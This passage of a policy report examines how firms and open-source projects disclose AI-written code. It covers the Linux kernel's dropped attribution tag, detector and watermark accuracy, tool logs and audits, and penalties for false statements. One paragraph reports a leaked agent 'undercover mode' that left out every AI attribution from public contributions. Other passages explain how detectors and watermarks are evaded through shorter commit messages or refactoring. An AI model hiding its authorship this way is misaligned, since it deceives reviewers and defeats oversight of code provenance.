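Even if the Commission had included source code, the marks would have left out much of what a supervisor wants to know. AI companies don't have to record the content's full history, so a mark could show that an AI wrote a function but not whether anyone had read it.

California's AI Transparency Act doesn't cover source code either. As passed in 2024, it requires makers of popular generative AI systems to mark images, video and audio, but not text. A later bill, SB 1000, would amend it. GitHub, Hugging Face (which hosts AI models) and two other companies have asked for changes to that bill, but their complaint is about licensing rather than labelling code. The bill would make developers revoke the licence of anyone who uses their work without meeting certain obligations. Open-source licences are meant to be irrevocable, so that people can build on a project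 without worrying that its owner will withdraw it. The companies prefer the EU's code of practice, which lets open-source developers explain good practice in their documentation instead.

A disclosure mandate for critical software could run into the same conflict. If it required open-source projects to withdraw their code from any firm that deleted an AI label, no bank could safely build on them. A better rule would place the duty on the firm that ships the product, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does.

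### What open-source projects ask contributors to declare

Open-source maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, are much more interested in AI-written code than lawmakers are. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, a survey of AI policies, found that 48.8% required disclosure, 46.6% gave no guidance on it and 4.6% explicitly did not require it. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* reports a similar figure, 60 of 118 policies. That count may be slightly too high, because it includes the policy of Electron, a toolkit for building desktop apps, which says only "We encourage disclosure".

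The projects differ on how much AI use a contributor can leave unmentioned:

| Project | What contributors should declare | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spec Kit | Any kind of AI assistance | Pull request or issue |
| Linux kernel, until late 2026 | Any sort of advanced coding tool | Commit message |
| Electron | AI tools that "meaningfully assist" | Commit message |
| Blender (first proposal) | AI output that makes up a significant part of the contribution | Commit message, for code |
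| Bioconductor | Any non-trivial portion that is AI-generated or copied | Pull request and the code itself |

A rule that covers any use of AI is easy to understand, but it treats a suggested variable name like a whole new module. Limiting the rule to substantial use avoids this, but people can honestly disagree about what counts as substantial. One kernel developer asked on the project's mailing list how to handle AI used for reviewing commits. Their change contained no AI-written code, but its description quoted problems an AI had flagged. The developer saw a big difference between using AI to find a problem and using it to write new code, but the rule didn't distinguish between them.

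*AI Contributions Policy Proposal*, written for the 3D graphics program Blender, is mainly about reviewers' time. It objects to contributors who pass on AI output they don't fully understand, which leaves reviewers in effect talking to an AI through a go-between. Reviewers often spend longer teaching a newcomer than they would need to make the change themselves, because the newcomer may become a regular contributor, so they want to know whether there is a person to teach. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also emphasizes understanding. The policy it adopted in February 2026 requires contributors to understand the code they submit and to write the comments and documentation themselves.

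Other projects focus more on licences. Bioconductor's *AI policy and Third Party Code*, which covers software for biologists, treats AI-written code like code copied from another project. The contributor has to give its source and make sure that Bioconductor may redistribute it. The number of AI-written lines is a poor guide to licensing problems, as an example from the Blender discussion shows. An AI drafted a change for a Blender developer. About 200 lines repeated what the program already did for other types of data. Another 20 converted numbers between formats, and the developer couldn't easily tell whether those lines were correct or who held the copyright. The developer replaced them with code from a source with a licence known to be compatible.

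The penalties are mild. Under Blender's proposal, reviewers who strongly suspect a violation could close the pull request without reviewing it. The kernel's rule stated that leaving out the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work".

### The Linux kernel's tag

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone, adopted a disclosure rule in spring 2026 and gave it up before the end of the year. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, promised to put the rule in writing without committing to enforce it. Contributors had to add a line like this to the commit message:

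`Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`

The line gives the AI tool and the model, followed by two conventional programs that check code for mistakes.

In July, Corbet circulated a patch by Christian Brauner that replaced the name of the model with "LLM" (*Coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, 2026). Brauner thought the names gave AI companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. They probably are of little use to a reviewer who has the code, but a supervisor trying to trace one model's mistake through forty banks would need them. Corbet also noted that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before accepting patches.

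Another developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to abolish the tag. He argued that many people tried in good faith to use it but not everyone did, and that it was "not clear why we want to collect this info". Pinchart, replying to *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), pointed out that contributors would still be asked to disclose tools that generate code under a separate kernel document. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, responded to Layton's complaint about compliance by writing, "Then let's move to get people to follow it" (quoted in Stoakes's message in the same discussion, 2026).

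By October, Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Levin himself now proposed removing the requirement. Only about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the version under development carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued in the same discussion that what matters is whether developers understand their code. The latest version of *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, no longer mentions the tag.

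The kernel's developers dropped the tag that recorded AI's involvement, but the documentation still imposes two related duties. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code, and that person takes full responsibility for the change. Anyone who uses an AI assistant to find and fix a bug must say if the fix could not be built or tested. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on untested fixes.

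### How many contributors comply

The 10% figure isn't enough to calculate the kernel's compliance rate, because nobody has counted the AI-assisted commits without a tag. The rate would be 20% if AI helped with half of all commits, and 50% if it helped with a fifth of them.

Scientific software projects have even lower disclosure rates. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) searched the records of 11 quantum computing projects and eight other scientific projects written in Python. The eight other projects all ask about AI on their pull request forms, yet in the median project only 4.56% of 2026 pull requests disclosed any. Only three of the quantum projects ask, and the median for the quantum group was 0.43%. Asking may help, though the two groups' contributors could also differ in how much they use AI. A few people can distort such figures. In one project, half of the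 year's commits disclosed AI use, but a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

Automatic searches can also count ordinary mentions of AI as disclosures. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits, nearly all of which mentioned an AI tool. Of those that did, only 31% clearly disclosed that AI had generated or helped with the code. Another 68% mentioned a tool for some other reason, as in "add Copilot support".

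Some people who leave out the kernel's tag don't know about it, and others omit it on purpose. Madhavapeddy's *A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code* (2026), which is about a programming language, reports that people were reluctant to declare AI use because they expected others to judge them. Staying silent also carries little risk. In an earlier discussion of the kernel's tag, one developer said that people can deny using AI, and that nobody can prove it definitively even when the signs are obvious.

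These rules are aimed mostly at newcomers, who also have the strongest incentive to hide their use of AI. A newcomer who admits that AI wrote a Blender patch may get less patience and teaching from the reviewer than one who hides it. Participants in Blender's discussion doubted that careless contributors would read the policy at all. The best reply was that an honest disclosure still saves time, because the reviewer no longer has to investigate a suspicion.

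### Declarations that somebody uses

There is little good evidence on how reviewers treat declared AI-written code. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as unlabelled ones. But some kernel maintainers say disclosure affects their work. In another reply to Layton's patch, one wrote that they cared about "how do I review this patch", not statistics, and that the tag gave them the signal they needed.

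This maintainer wanted a standard tag because it is clearer than free text, but others thought the information belonged in the cover letter, a message that introduces a set of patches to reviewers. According to an article that LPAR quotes, kernel developers eventually agreed on the cover letter. Reviewers see it while they can still ask for more tests, and unlike a tag in the commit message, it doesn't have to become part of the code's permanent history.

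Blender's proposal changed in a similar way. The second version drops the general duty to disclose AI use. Contributors would instead describe how they used their tools when they make a large change or work on code they don't know well, so that the reviewer knows what to focus on and what the contributor may have missed.

Software can also act on a declaration. Madhavapeddy proposes attaching one of four labels to OCaml code, from "none" to "autonomous", which means an AI wrote the code without human oversight. A missing label would mean "unknown". The software that selects a project's packages could then give priority to those a person had reviewed. Filed declarations often depend on someone remembering to read them. His system avoids that weakness, though it is voluntary and relies on honest labels.

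Declaring AI-written code has little effect on review if reviewers treat every change the same way. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, describes a new review bot and plans to run several AI models on patches. If those models eventually check every patch, reviewers won't need a tag to decide which ones get the extra check.

LPAR objects that without tags, it will be hard to tell whether AI introduced a serious defect. A cover letter on a public mailing list may still be there years later, but finding the right one takes much more effort than reading a tag beside the faulty code. LPAR also makes a weaker argument, that companies could then ignore the kernel's open-source licence, since nobody could separate the human-written parts that copyright protects. This goes too far, because people wrote most of the kernel long before coding agents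 existed and its history shows who they were.

That matters more for a bank than for the kernel. A bank's reviewer needs to know before release that an agent wrote a change and that nobody has tested it. An investigator may need the same facts two years later, after an outage. So the bank has reason to keep the record after its reviewers are done with it, as long as somebody will have to open it after a failure or during an inspection. An annual return that nobody had such a reason to open would be closer to the copyright form, which mostly sits unread unless there is a lawsuit. Because the bank employs its programmers and chooses their tools, it also doesn't have to depend, as the kernel's maintainers do, on thousands of strangers remembering to type a tag.

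## How an outsider could check a disclosure

A bank can order its staff and agents to record who wrote each change, but its supervisor still has to decide whether to believe the record. The supervisor could use a detector that looks for signs of AI in the code's style, check for a hidden watermark left by the AI company, read the records that coding tools keep, or audit the bank. So far, records and audits look much more useful than detectors and watermarks, even though researchers have put a lot of effort into the latter, which would let an outsider check code without trusting the firm that supplied it.

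### Inferring authorship from style

A detector is usually a machine-learning model trained on code labelled "human" or "AI". It learns statistical differences in features such as variable names, comments and layout, and uses them to score new code. Most detectors need the source code, so a regulator could run one on a bank's software but most customers couldn't.

Detectors work best on code that resembles their training examples. For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) trained a range of detectors on solutions to algorithmic problems in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages and other kinds of program. The scores below are averages across detectors. A perfect detector would score 1; missed AI code and false alarms both lower the score.

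| Code in the test | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Familiar language, familiar kind of program | 0.63 |
| Unfamiliar language, familiar kind of program | 0.42 |
| Familiar language, unfamiliar kind of program | 0.20 |
| Unfamiliar language, unfamiliar kind of program | 0.21 |

Random guessing would have scored 0.46 on the whole test, slightly better than the best detector trained in the study. The unfamiliar programs were research code and general-purpose software, and a bank's payment system is much more like those than like an algorithm puzzle. *MultiAIGCD* (2025) found that accuracy also fell sharply for Go when the detectors had trained only on other programming languages.

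Detectors have more trouble with edited code. When Orel and colleagues added a "hybrid" category for human code that a model had rewritten or completed, their best detector labelled 58% of that code fully AI-written. *Droid* (2025) found that most detectors were almost useless against AI-written code that somebody had deliberately made to look human. Detectors' mistakes can also be unfair to individuals. In the human-or-AI test, every detector misclassified some of the same human-written samples, but no AI-written sample was misclassified by all of them. Orel and colleagues examined those human-written samples and found nothing typical of AI in them.

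Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, ran a test closer to what an inspector would do. They collected commits from 1,226 real projects, removed the tags that coding agents use to sign their work, and checked whether detectors could still identify the agents' commits. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector gave the agent's the higher score 86% of the time. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits, and about two-thirds of the commits the detector flagged were labelled human. Some of these may have been written by AI, because a commit was labelled human if it had no recognised AI tag.

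Most of the detector's success came from the commit messages rather than the code. The typical Claude Code message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for a person's. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size, the detectors did only slightly better than chance on Claude Code. A firm that wanted to hide its use of agents could tell them to write shorter messages.

Detectors are also weak on agents missing from their training data. The same type of detector, trained without Claude Code commits, ranked a Claude Code commit as more likely to be AI-written than a human one only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. A simpler detector based mostly on message length and change size did so 70% of the time. Without special training, GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, did about as well as the main trained detectors, so using a more capable model doesn't solve the problem.

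Detectors score much higher on easier tasks. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a score of 97.2%, but every pull request in that test came from one of five known agents, and the detector only had to identify which one.

If the best detector in the test by Horikawa and colleagues kept the same error rates at a firm where agents make 90% of the commits, nearly 99% of the commits it flagged would be AI-written. Guessing "AI" every time would already be right 90% of the time, though. People would have written only about 17% of the commits the detector labelled human, so it would be of very little use to an inspector looking for the few components that people wrote.

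### Estimating a share despite the errors

A detector that is often wrong about a single file can still estimate the AI share across thousands of files well if we know how often it is wrong. Daniotti et al. (2026) used this approach to estimate that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions that American programmers contributed to public projects on GitHub by the end of 2024. For human examples, they mostly used functions from 2018, before capable coding models existed. For AI examples, they had one model describe each human function in English and another write a new function from the description.

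An earlier version of the study, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), *Who is using AI to code?*, gives the correction:

AI share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written files and 5% of human-written ones. A supervisor runs it on 1,000 of a bank's files, 900 of which AI wrote. The detector flags 810 of the 900 and 5 of the other 100, or 815 in total. The formula gives (0.815 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), which is 90%, the true share.

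Then the bank switches to a new model with a less recognisable style, and the detector catches only 70% of the AI-written files. It now flags 630 of them and 5 human-written files, 635 in total. If the supervisor doesn't know about the drop and uses the old correction, the estimate falls to 69%.

False alarms matter more at a firm that uses little AI. The last two rows below show a bank where AI wrote 100 of the 1,000 files.

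| Situation | Files flagged | Estimated AI share | True AI share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector works as expected | 815 | 90% | 90% |
| New model, detection rate falls to 70% | 635 | 69% | 90% |
| Little AI use, detector works as expected | 135 | 10% | 10% |
| Little AI use, false alarm rate rises to 15% | 225 | 21% | 10% |

In the second row, a bank that truthfully reported 90% would appear to be exaggerating, and one that falsely reported 69% would pass the check. Testing more files wouldn't help, because the random error from a sample of 1,000 is only about three percentage points either way. The supervisor would have to remeasure the detector's error rates on code from the new model.

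Both error rates change in practice. Daniotti et al. found that their detector was somewhat less accurate on newer models, although retraining helped. Horikawa and colleagues found that one detector's success with GitHub Copilot fell from 83% to 61% within ten months, partly because Copilot's commits less often used a standard message template. People's commits have changed too. They have longer messages and more changed lines per file than before coding assistants existed, so old human code is an increasingly poor guide to how people write code now.

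Daniotti et al. take some confidence from Microsoft and Amazon reporting similar shares for their own code, but this is weak support because the companies were measuring different code. The method is probably good enough to follow trends across a country, but it can't justify accusing one bank of getting its figure wrong by 20 points.

### Why code is hard to watermark

An AI company could instead watermark its model's output so that anyone with a secret key can recognise it. A language model writes one token at a time and usually has several plausible choices for the next one. A typical watermark uses the key to divide the possible tokens into two groups at each step, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them. Readers don't notice this, but anyone with the key can count how many tokens come from the favoured group.

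Suppose a passage of ordinary prose contains 200 tokens where the model could plausibly have chosen a different token, and 130 of them are from the favoured group. Unmarked text would average 100, and would reach 130 less than once in 10,000 passages. Code offers far fewer such choices, since an open bracket has to be closed and a variable has to keep its name. If a function of the same length contains only 20 choices, the same 65% share is 13 favoured tokens, and unmarked code would reach that count about 13% of the time.

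Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *CODE ACROSTIC*, try to get around this by putting the watermark in the parts of the code where the model has more choice. They also found that deleting the comments, which has no effect on how the program runs, makes earlier code watermarks much less effective. An automatic formatter, which many teams run on every change, would erase any mark hidden in spacing or line breaks.

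Rewriting the code does more damage. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) tested a watermark added after the code was written. The researchers had other models refactor the code, or reorganise it without changing what it does. The mark survived in 32.8% of cases when GPT-3.5, a very old model, did the work, and the researchers attribute even that to GPT-3.5 leaving some of the code unchanged. Stronger models choose all the names, operators and structure afresh. The researchers conclude that this limits every watermark added to the form of finished code.

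Newer watermarks survive rewriting better. *SWaRL* (2026) lost only 3% to 9% of its detection score when one model rewrote the code, though that model was tiny by current standards. *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the watermark over several rounds against a model that repeatedly rewrites the code to remove it, and reports good results against five language models. Watermarks may therefore become fairly robust, but a bank constantly rewrites its code for ordinary reasons, and a watermark would have to survive years of those changes.

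Even a perfect watermark would work only if AI companies marked their models' code and gave supervisors a way to check it, and the EU has exempted source code from its marking requirement. A bank that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could turn the watermark off. A missing watermark would therefore be almost no evidence that a person wrote the code, though a strong one would be good evidence that a particular company's model did.

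### Tags and line-level logs

Recording who wrote a line when it is written is much easier than working it out later. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes how agents identify themselves. Most often, they add themselves to the commit message as a co-author. Less commonly, they make the commit from their own account, and some add a line such as "Generated by: Claude". Liu and colleagues found identifiable traces of 29 AI coding tools in public projects.

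Tags can miss most of the AI-written code in a project. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem* (2026) describes a project in which language models wrote all the formal code for a computer-checked mathematical proof. Only 788 of its 2,778 commits (28.4%) carried an agent's name, because in the early months the agents ran on researchers' own computers and committed under the researchers' names. The team set up separate accounts and tags only later. A bank that counted its tags in good faith could likewise underreport its AI-written code.

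The tools' settings also affect the count. According to Horikawa and colleagues, Claude Code lets users replace its tag with any text, and Cursor lets users and administrators turn its tag off.

Commit tags can also overstate AI use. In April 2026 Microsoft changed the default in VS Code, a popular code editor, so that commits credited Copilot as a co-author. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that the credit appeared even when AI had written nothing and the user had switched the AI features off. One user worried about appearing to have used an AI tool that their employer hadn't approved. Microsoft restored the old default after complaints. An inspector who compared tags from March and April could have mistaken the new setting for a sudden rise in AI use.

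Claude Code's source code leaked in March 2026, and *Inside Claude Code* reports that it contained a previously undisclosed "undercover mode". Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* explains that this mode told the agent to leave out any mention of AI when contributing to public projects, including the co-author line. Critics saw an AI pretending to be a human developer, while others pointed out that most of the instructions were about keeping Anthropic's internal code names secret. Both readings could be right, but either way the contributions would carry no tag showing that AI was involved. A regulator that relied on tags would therefore depend on choices that AI companies can make and change without telling anyone.

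Line-level logs are more detailed than tags. Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* advertises an extension to Git, the program most developers use to track changes, that links each AI-written line to the agent, model and prompt behind it. Git AI says the link survives when developers merge, reorder or combine commits, when ordinary records often get lost. That would give a supervisor nearly everything needed to trace one model's mistake through a bank's software. But these are a vendor's claims, and the extension can't recover the history of code written before a firm installed it. Git AI is now part of OpenAI, which sells coding agents, so a regulator might want someone else to test the log before treating it as evidence.

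It also helps to know which account uploaded each change. *GitHub Ties Every Commit to the Account That Pushed It* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub is testing a feature for business customers that records the authenticated account that uploaded each commit. Ordinary commits show whatever author name the developer's computer supplies, so anyone can enter a colleague's name. The new record would be harder to fake, but it wouldn't show whether a person or an agent wrote the code. It would be most useful at a bank that had given every agent its own account.

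### Signed build records

An inspector also needs to know that the code in the repository is the code the firm released. Otherwise a firm could show a labelled history for one version of its software and ship another. Signed build records address this, and the best-known standards for them are SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) and in-toto.

Under SLSA, the build service, which turns source code into a finished program, produces a statement that gives the commit it used, how it built the program and the hash of the resulting file. At the stricter levels, it signs the statement with a key that developers can't reach, so they can't easily forge one. The in-toto framework covers more steps, such as testing and packaging. Whoever carries out a step signs a list of the files that went in and came out. A checker can then confirm that an approved person or system did each step and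 that nobody swapped a file between steps.

Suppose Calder Payments, the invented supplier from earlier, ships version 4.2.1 of payment-router. A bank computes the file's hash and finds it in Calder's signed build record, which identifies the commit the file was built from. An inspector with access to the repository opens that commit and uses the line-level log to find the agent that rewrote the daily-limit check. Without the build record, the inspector would have to take Calder's word that the log belongs to the program the bank is running.

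A signed log can still be wrong. If an engineer pasted the limit check from a chatbot and committed it under their own name, every signature would still be valid. Neither standard appears to have a built-in field for AI authorship, but in-toto lets people define new kinds of statement, so an industry could add one.

### Comparing a statement with other evidence

An auditor can check a firm's statement against records the firm kept for other reasons. Suppose Marlow Bank reports that agents wrote 10% of its new payments code last quarter, but its invoices show that every engineer on the payments team used a coding agent heavily each day. The auditor then has good reason to ask questions, though the report could still be true, because agents also read code, run tests and write things that people throw away.

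The auditor could then choose at random 100 changes that Marlow labelled as human-written, and compare each with the coding tools' logs. If a log shows an agent writing the same lines an hour before the commit, the label is wrong. If the logs contradict none of the 100 labels, the auditor can be 95% confident that they would contradict fewer than 3% of all the human-written labels.

Detectors may be more useful as part of an audit than they are alone. In the tests by Horikawa and colleagues, 32% of the most suspicious 1% of commits came from agents, compared with 5.9% of all commits. An auditor trying to find hidden AI use, rather than estimate how common it is, would find about five times as many cases by starting with those commits as by checking the same number at random. The auditor could also look for files of instructions to coding agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding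 Agents* (2026) found them in roughly 6,000 of 22,854 popular public projects. A firm with such a file would find it hard to claim that it never uses agents.

There seems to be no published price for such an audit. If each change took half an hour to check, 100 changes would take 50 hours and cost roughly €10,000 at €200 an hour. A large bank would need hardly any more samples than a small one, since precision depends mostly on how many changes the auditor checks. Getting the logs into a usable state would probably cost more than checking them, especially at a bank with several coding tools and decades-old systems.

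Bank supervisors are best placed to check a disclosure because they can demand the logs and invoices. A bank's internal auditors have similar access, though APRA found that many of them lack the skills. Few customers could audit a supplier themselves, but forty banks that buy from Calder could accept one report from an independent auditor, which would be cheaper than forty inspections. Mondaq's *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms Significant Upward Trajectory* explains that the US Defense Department's new cybersecurity certification programme will require this kind of third-party verification for many defence contractors.

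AI companies' usage logs would be especially good evidence, because the firm under audit can't edit them. But they wouldn't cover a model the firm ran on its own computers, or an engineer's use of a personal chatbot account at home. An audit can therefore show that a disclosure is false more easily than it can confirm that one is true.

### Penalties for false statements

A firm may also tell the truth to avoid being penalized for lying. The US False Claims Act penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a contractor can't avoid liability by choosing not to check whether its claims are true. Since October 2021, the Justice Department has used the Act against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity.

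A recent case shows why firms' statements need checking. LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, had to follow federal security requirements and score itself on them. National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) reports that the company gave itself 110, the highest possible score. Government assessors later gave it −170, on a scale that goes down to −203. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* describes the June 2026 settlement. The claims remain allegations, and no court has found LOGZONE liable.

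The government can pursue a company over vulnerable software before anyone attacks it. In a settlement with Illumina, it took the position that the company's bills were false even if nobody had broken in, according to National Law Review. A former Illumina director received $1.9 million of the settlement for reporting the company. Rewards like this could matter a lot for AI-written code, because an engineer at the firm may be the only person who knows that the labels are wrong.

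The Justice Department still brings such cases, but not often. Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement* describes a settlement with Honeywell Aerospace in September 2026. Data Protection Report's *The DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Lives On* (2026) counts nine cyber settlements in the 2025 fiscal year. They were worth $52 million, less than 1% of the $6.8 billion the government recovered under the Act.

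No known case under the Act concerns a false statement about who wrote a program. Such a case would need a precise statement. The LOGZONE case had one, a security score that assessors could recalculate from published rules. "AI wrote 30% of our code" has no such rules unless the government writes them. The statement would also have to matter to the government's decision to pay, and a percentage that nobody acts on probably wouldn't. "A person reviewed every change to this component before release" is much easier to enforce, because one unreviewed change would show it was false.

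The Act covers only claims on federal money, so it wouldn't apply to what Marlow tells its supervisor or what Calder tells a bank. A bank supervisor would have to use its own powers to punish false reports, and a customer would have to rely on its contract. Heavy penalties could also lead firms to disclose less, because their lawyers would often advise them to answer "unknown". A fair rule would punish a firm for hiding what is in its records, and give it time to build records it doesn't yet have.

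### Which disclosures each method can support

| Method | Firm-wide AI share | Component label | Provenance record | Failure report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector | A rough estimate, if somebody has recently measured its errors | Weak evidence, especially for mixed code | Can suggest which commits to inspect | Too unreliable for a single change |
| Watermark | A minimum at best | Can confirm one AI company's involvement | Can expose some missing entries | Useful only if the mark survives |
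| Tool logs and signed builds | A count for code written since the logs began | Good, if the logs cover each line | These are the record | Good, if the firm kept the logs |
| Audit | A check on the count, by sampling | A check on selected components | A test for missing or false entries | A close check of one change |

A detector could test only the firm-wide share reasonably well, and supervisors would find that disclosure the least useful. To check component labels and provenance records, an outsider would need logs that the firm started keeping before anyone asked for them, and an occasional audit of whether those logs are complete.

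A failure report is probably the easiest disclosure to check, even though no detector or watermark can establish whether AI wrote a particular function. The investigator has only a few changes to trace, the engineers still remember what they did, and their account can be checked against the tool logs if those still exist. DORA lets each bank decide how long to keep its logs, and a fault in AI-written code can stay hidden for years, so a regulator that wanted reliable failure reports would need to set a minimum retention period for coding-tool logs.

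## How customers and investors respond to disclosure

Even a disclosure that an auditor has confirmed changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. Existing disclosure laws suggest that customers and investors reward careful firms and punish careless ones less often than supporters of public disclosure expect. They seem to do so mostly when the information is simple and reaches them just as they are choosing.

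### Why good firms might disclose voluntarily

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that firms with good news will publish it even if no law requires them to, and that buyers will treat silence as bad news. Suppose five software vendors sell products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and buyers will pay a price equal to a product's quality. Each vendor can prove its product's quality. Buyers can't tell the silent vendors apart, so they pay each one the average for the silent group.

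If all five stay silent, each gets 3. Vendor 5 can get 5 by disclosing, so it does. The remaining four then average 2.5, which gives vendor 4 a stronger reason to disclose. Vendors 3 and 2 then disclose for the same reason.

| Vendors still silent | What buyers pay each of them | What the best one gets if disclosure is free | What it gets if disclosure costs 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.4 |
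| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.4 |

When disclosure is free, only vendor 1 stays silent, so buyers can tell that a silent vendor is vendor 1. When disclosure costs 0.6, vendor 2 also stays silent, because it would end up with 1.4 by disclosing and 1.5 by staying silent. Buyers then pay vendors 1 and 2 the same.

A mandate would make both vendors disclose, but that isn't obviously an improvement. They would spend a total of 1.2 to move 0.5 from vendor 1 to vendor 2. The mandate would be worthwhile only if it pushed vendor 1 to improve its product or prevented some harm that the price doesn't reflect, such as injuries to a hospital's patients.

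The argument also depends on buyers being able to check what vendors claim. If they can't, all five vendors will claim a quality of 5, and buyers will ignore the claims and pay each vendor 3, the average. A law that made firms publish how much of their critical software AI writes could have the same result, since outsiders can hardly check that figure without the firm's own logs.

Buyers also have to agree on what counts as good news. A vendor whose code is 90% AI-written can't be sure whether customers will see that as efficient or risky, so its silence tells them very little. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses firms that are unsure what their audience wants, and cites research showing that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings. Restaurants behaved similarly in Maricopa County, Arizona, which introduced voluntary hygiene grades in 2011.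 Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that restaurants posted their grade online after only 58% of inspections, and that the best A-grade restaurants posted theirs less often than the weaker ones. The researchers think some of the best restaurants stayed silent to show that they didn't need the grade.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known success of compulsory disclosure also involves restaurants. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but customers hadn't seen the results. By the end of 1998, most cities in the county had made display compulsory.

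In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie used inspection records, sales tax data and hospital admissions to measure the effect of restaurant hygiene grades. They estimated that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the grades were introduced, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

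Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades. For *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader looked for debates about adopting grades and found that officials and commentators cited the illness result in 61% of them. But their re-analysis did not support that result.

The original study used hospital records from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the records to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that Southern California had suffered a huge salmonella outbreak, which peaked around 1994 and came mainly from a single egg ranch. Illness was therefore already falling across the region when Los Angeles introduced the grades. When they applied the original method to the other Southern Californian counties, none of which had changed its grading policy, they found the same apparent effect. In 1998, the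 salmonella rate fell by 41% in Orange County, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply under the same title. They accepted that Los Angeles had done no better than the rest of Southern California, but suggested that its grades might also have benefited neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that any such benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles. Instead, the supposed effect was the same size everywhere within the first three months. The outbreak is a much more convincing explanation.

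Ho and colleagues didn't retest the findings on inspection scores and revenue. The revenue finding is still good evidence that customers read the grades. The higher scores are now harder to interpret, because Jin and Leslie had relied on the fall in illness to show that inspectors hadn't simply become more generous.

Restaurant grades have nearly every feature that makes a disclosure useful. A government inspector grades every restaurant on the same scale, and a customer who sees a C can easily eat elsewhere. By contrast, a firm that publishes the share of its critical software that AI writes calculates the figure itself by its own method, and its customers may need years to switch suppliers.

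How an authority presents the information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with San Francisco's hygiene scores on the customer review site Yelp. Posting the scores reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9%, and a restaurant that received one alert was less likely to get another. A regulator could similarly publish only serious software failures or missing software reviews, rather than a label for every component.

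### Data breach notices

American breach notification laws are closer to the failure report described earlier. They require an organisation that loses personal data to tell the people affected, and every state had such a law by 2018. Lawmakers hoped that customers would protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and that embarrassment would push firms to improve their security.

Data breach disclosure laws seem to have reduced identity theft slightly. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%. They compared complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, using the fact that states passed their laws at different times. In a draft of the study, they also set out the case against notices, including Fred Cate's argument that a notice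 is too little if a breach causes harm and an unnecessary cost if it doesn't.

In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) examined which parts of the laws made a difference. He used a method called synthetic control, comparing each state with a weighted mix of other states that had similar trends before the law changed.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
| --- | --- |
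| Firms must notify the people affected | 3–5% fewer |
| Firms must also notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
| Firms must notify people even when they judge the risk of harm to be low | About 5% more |

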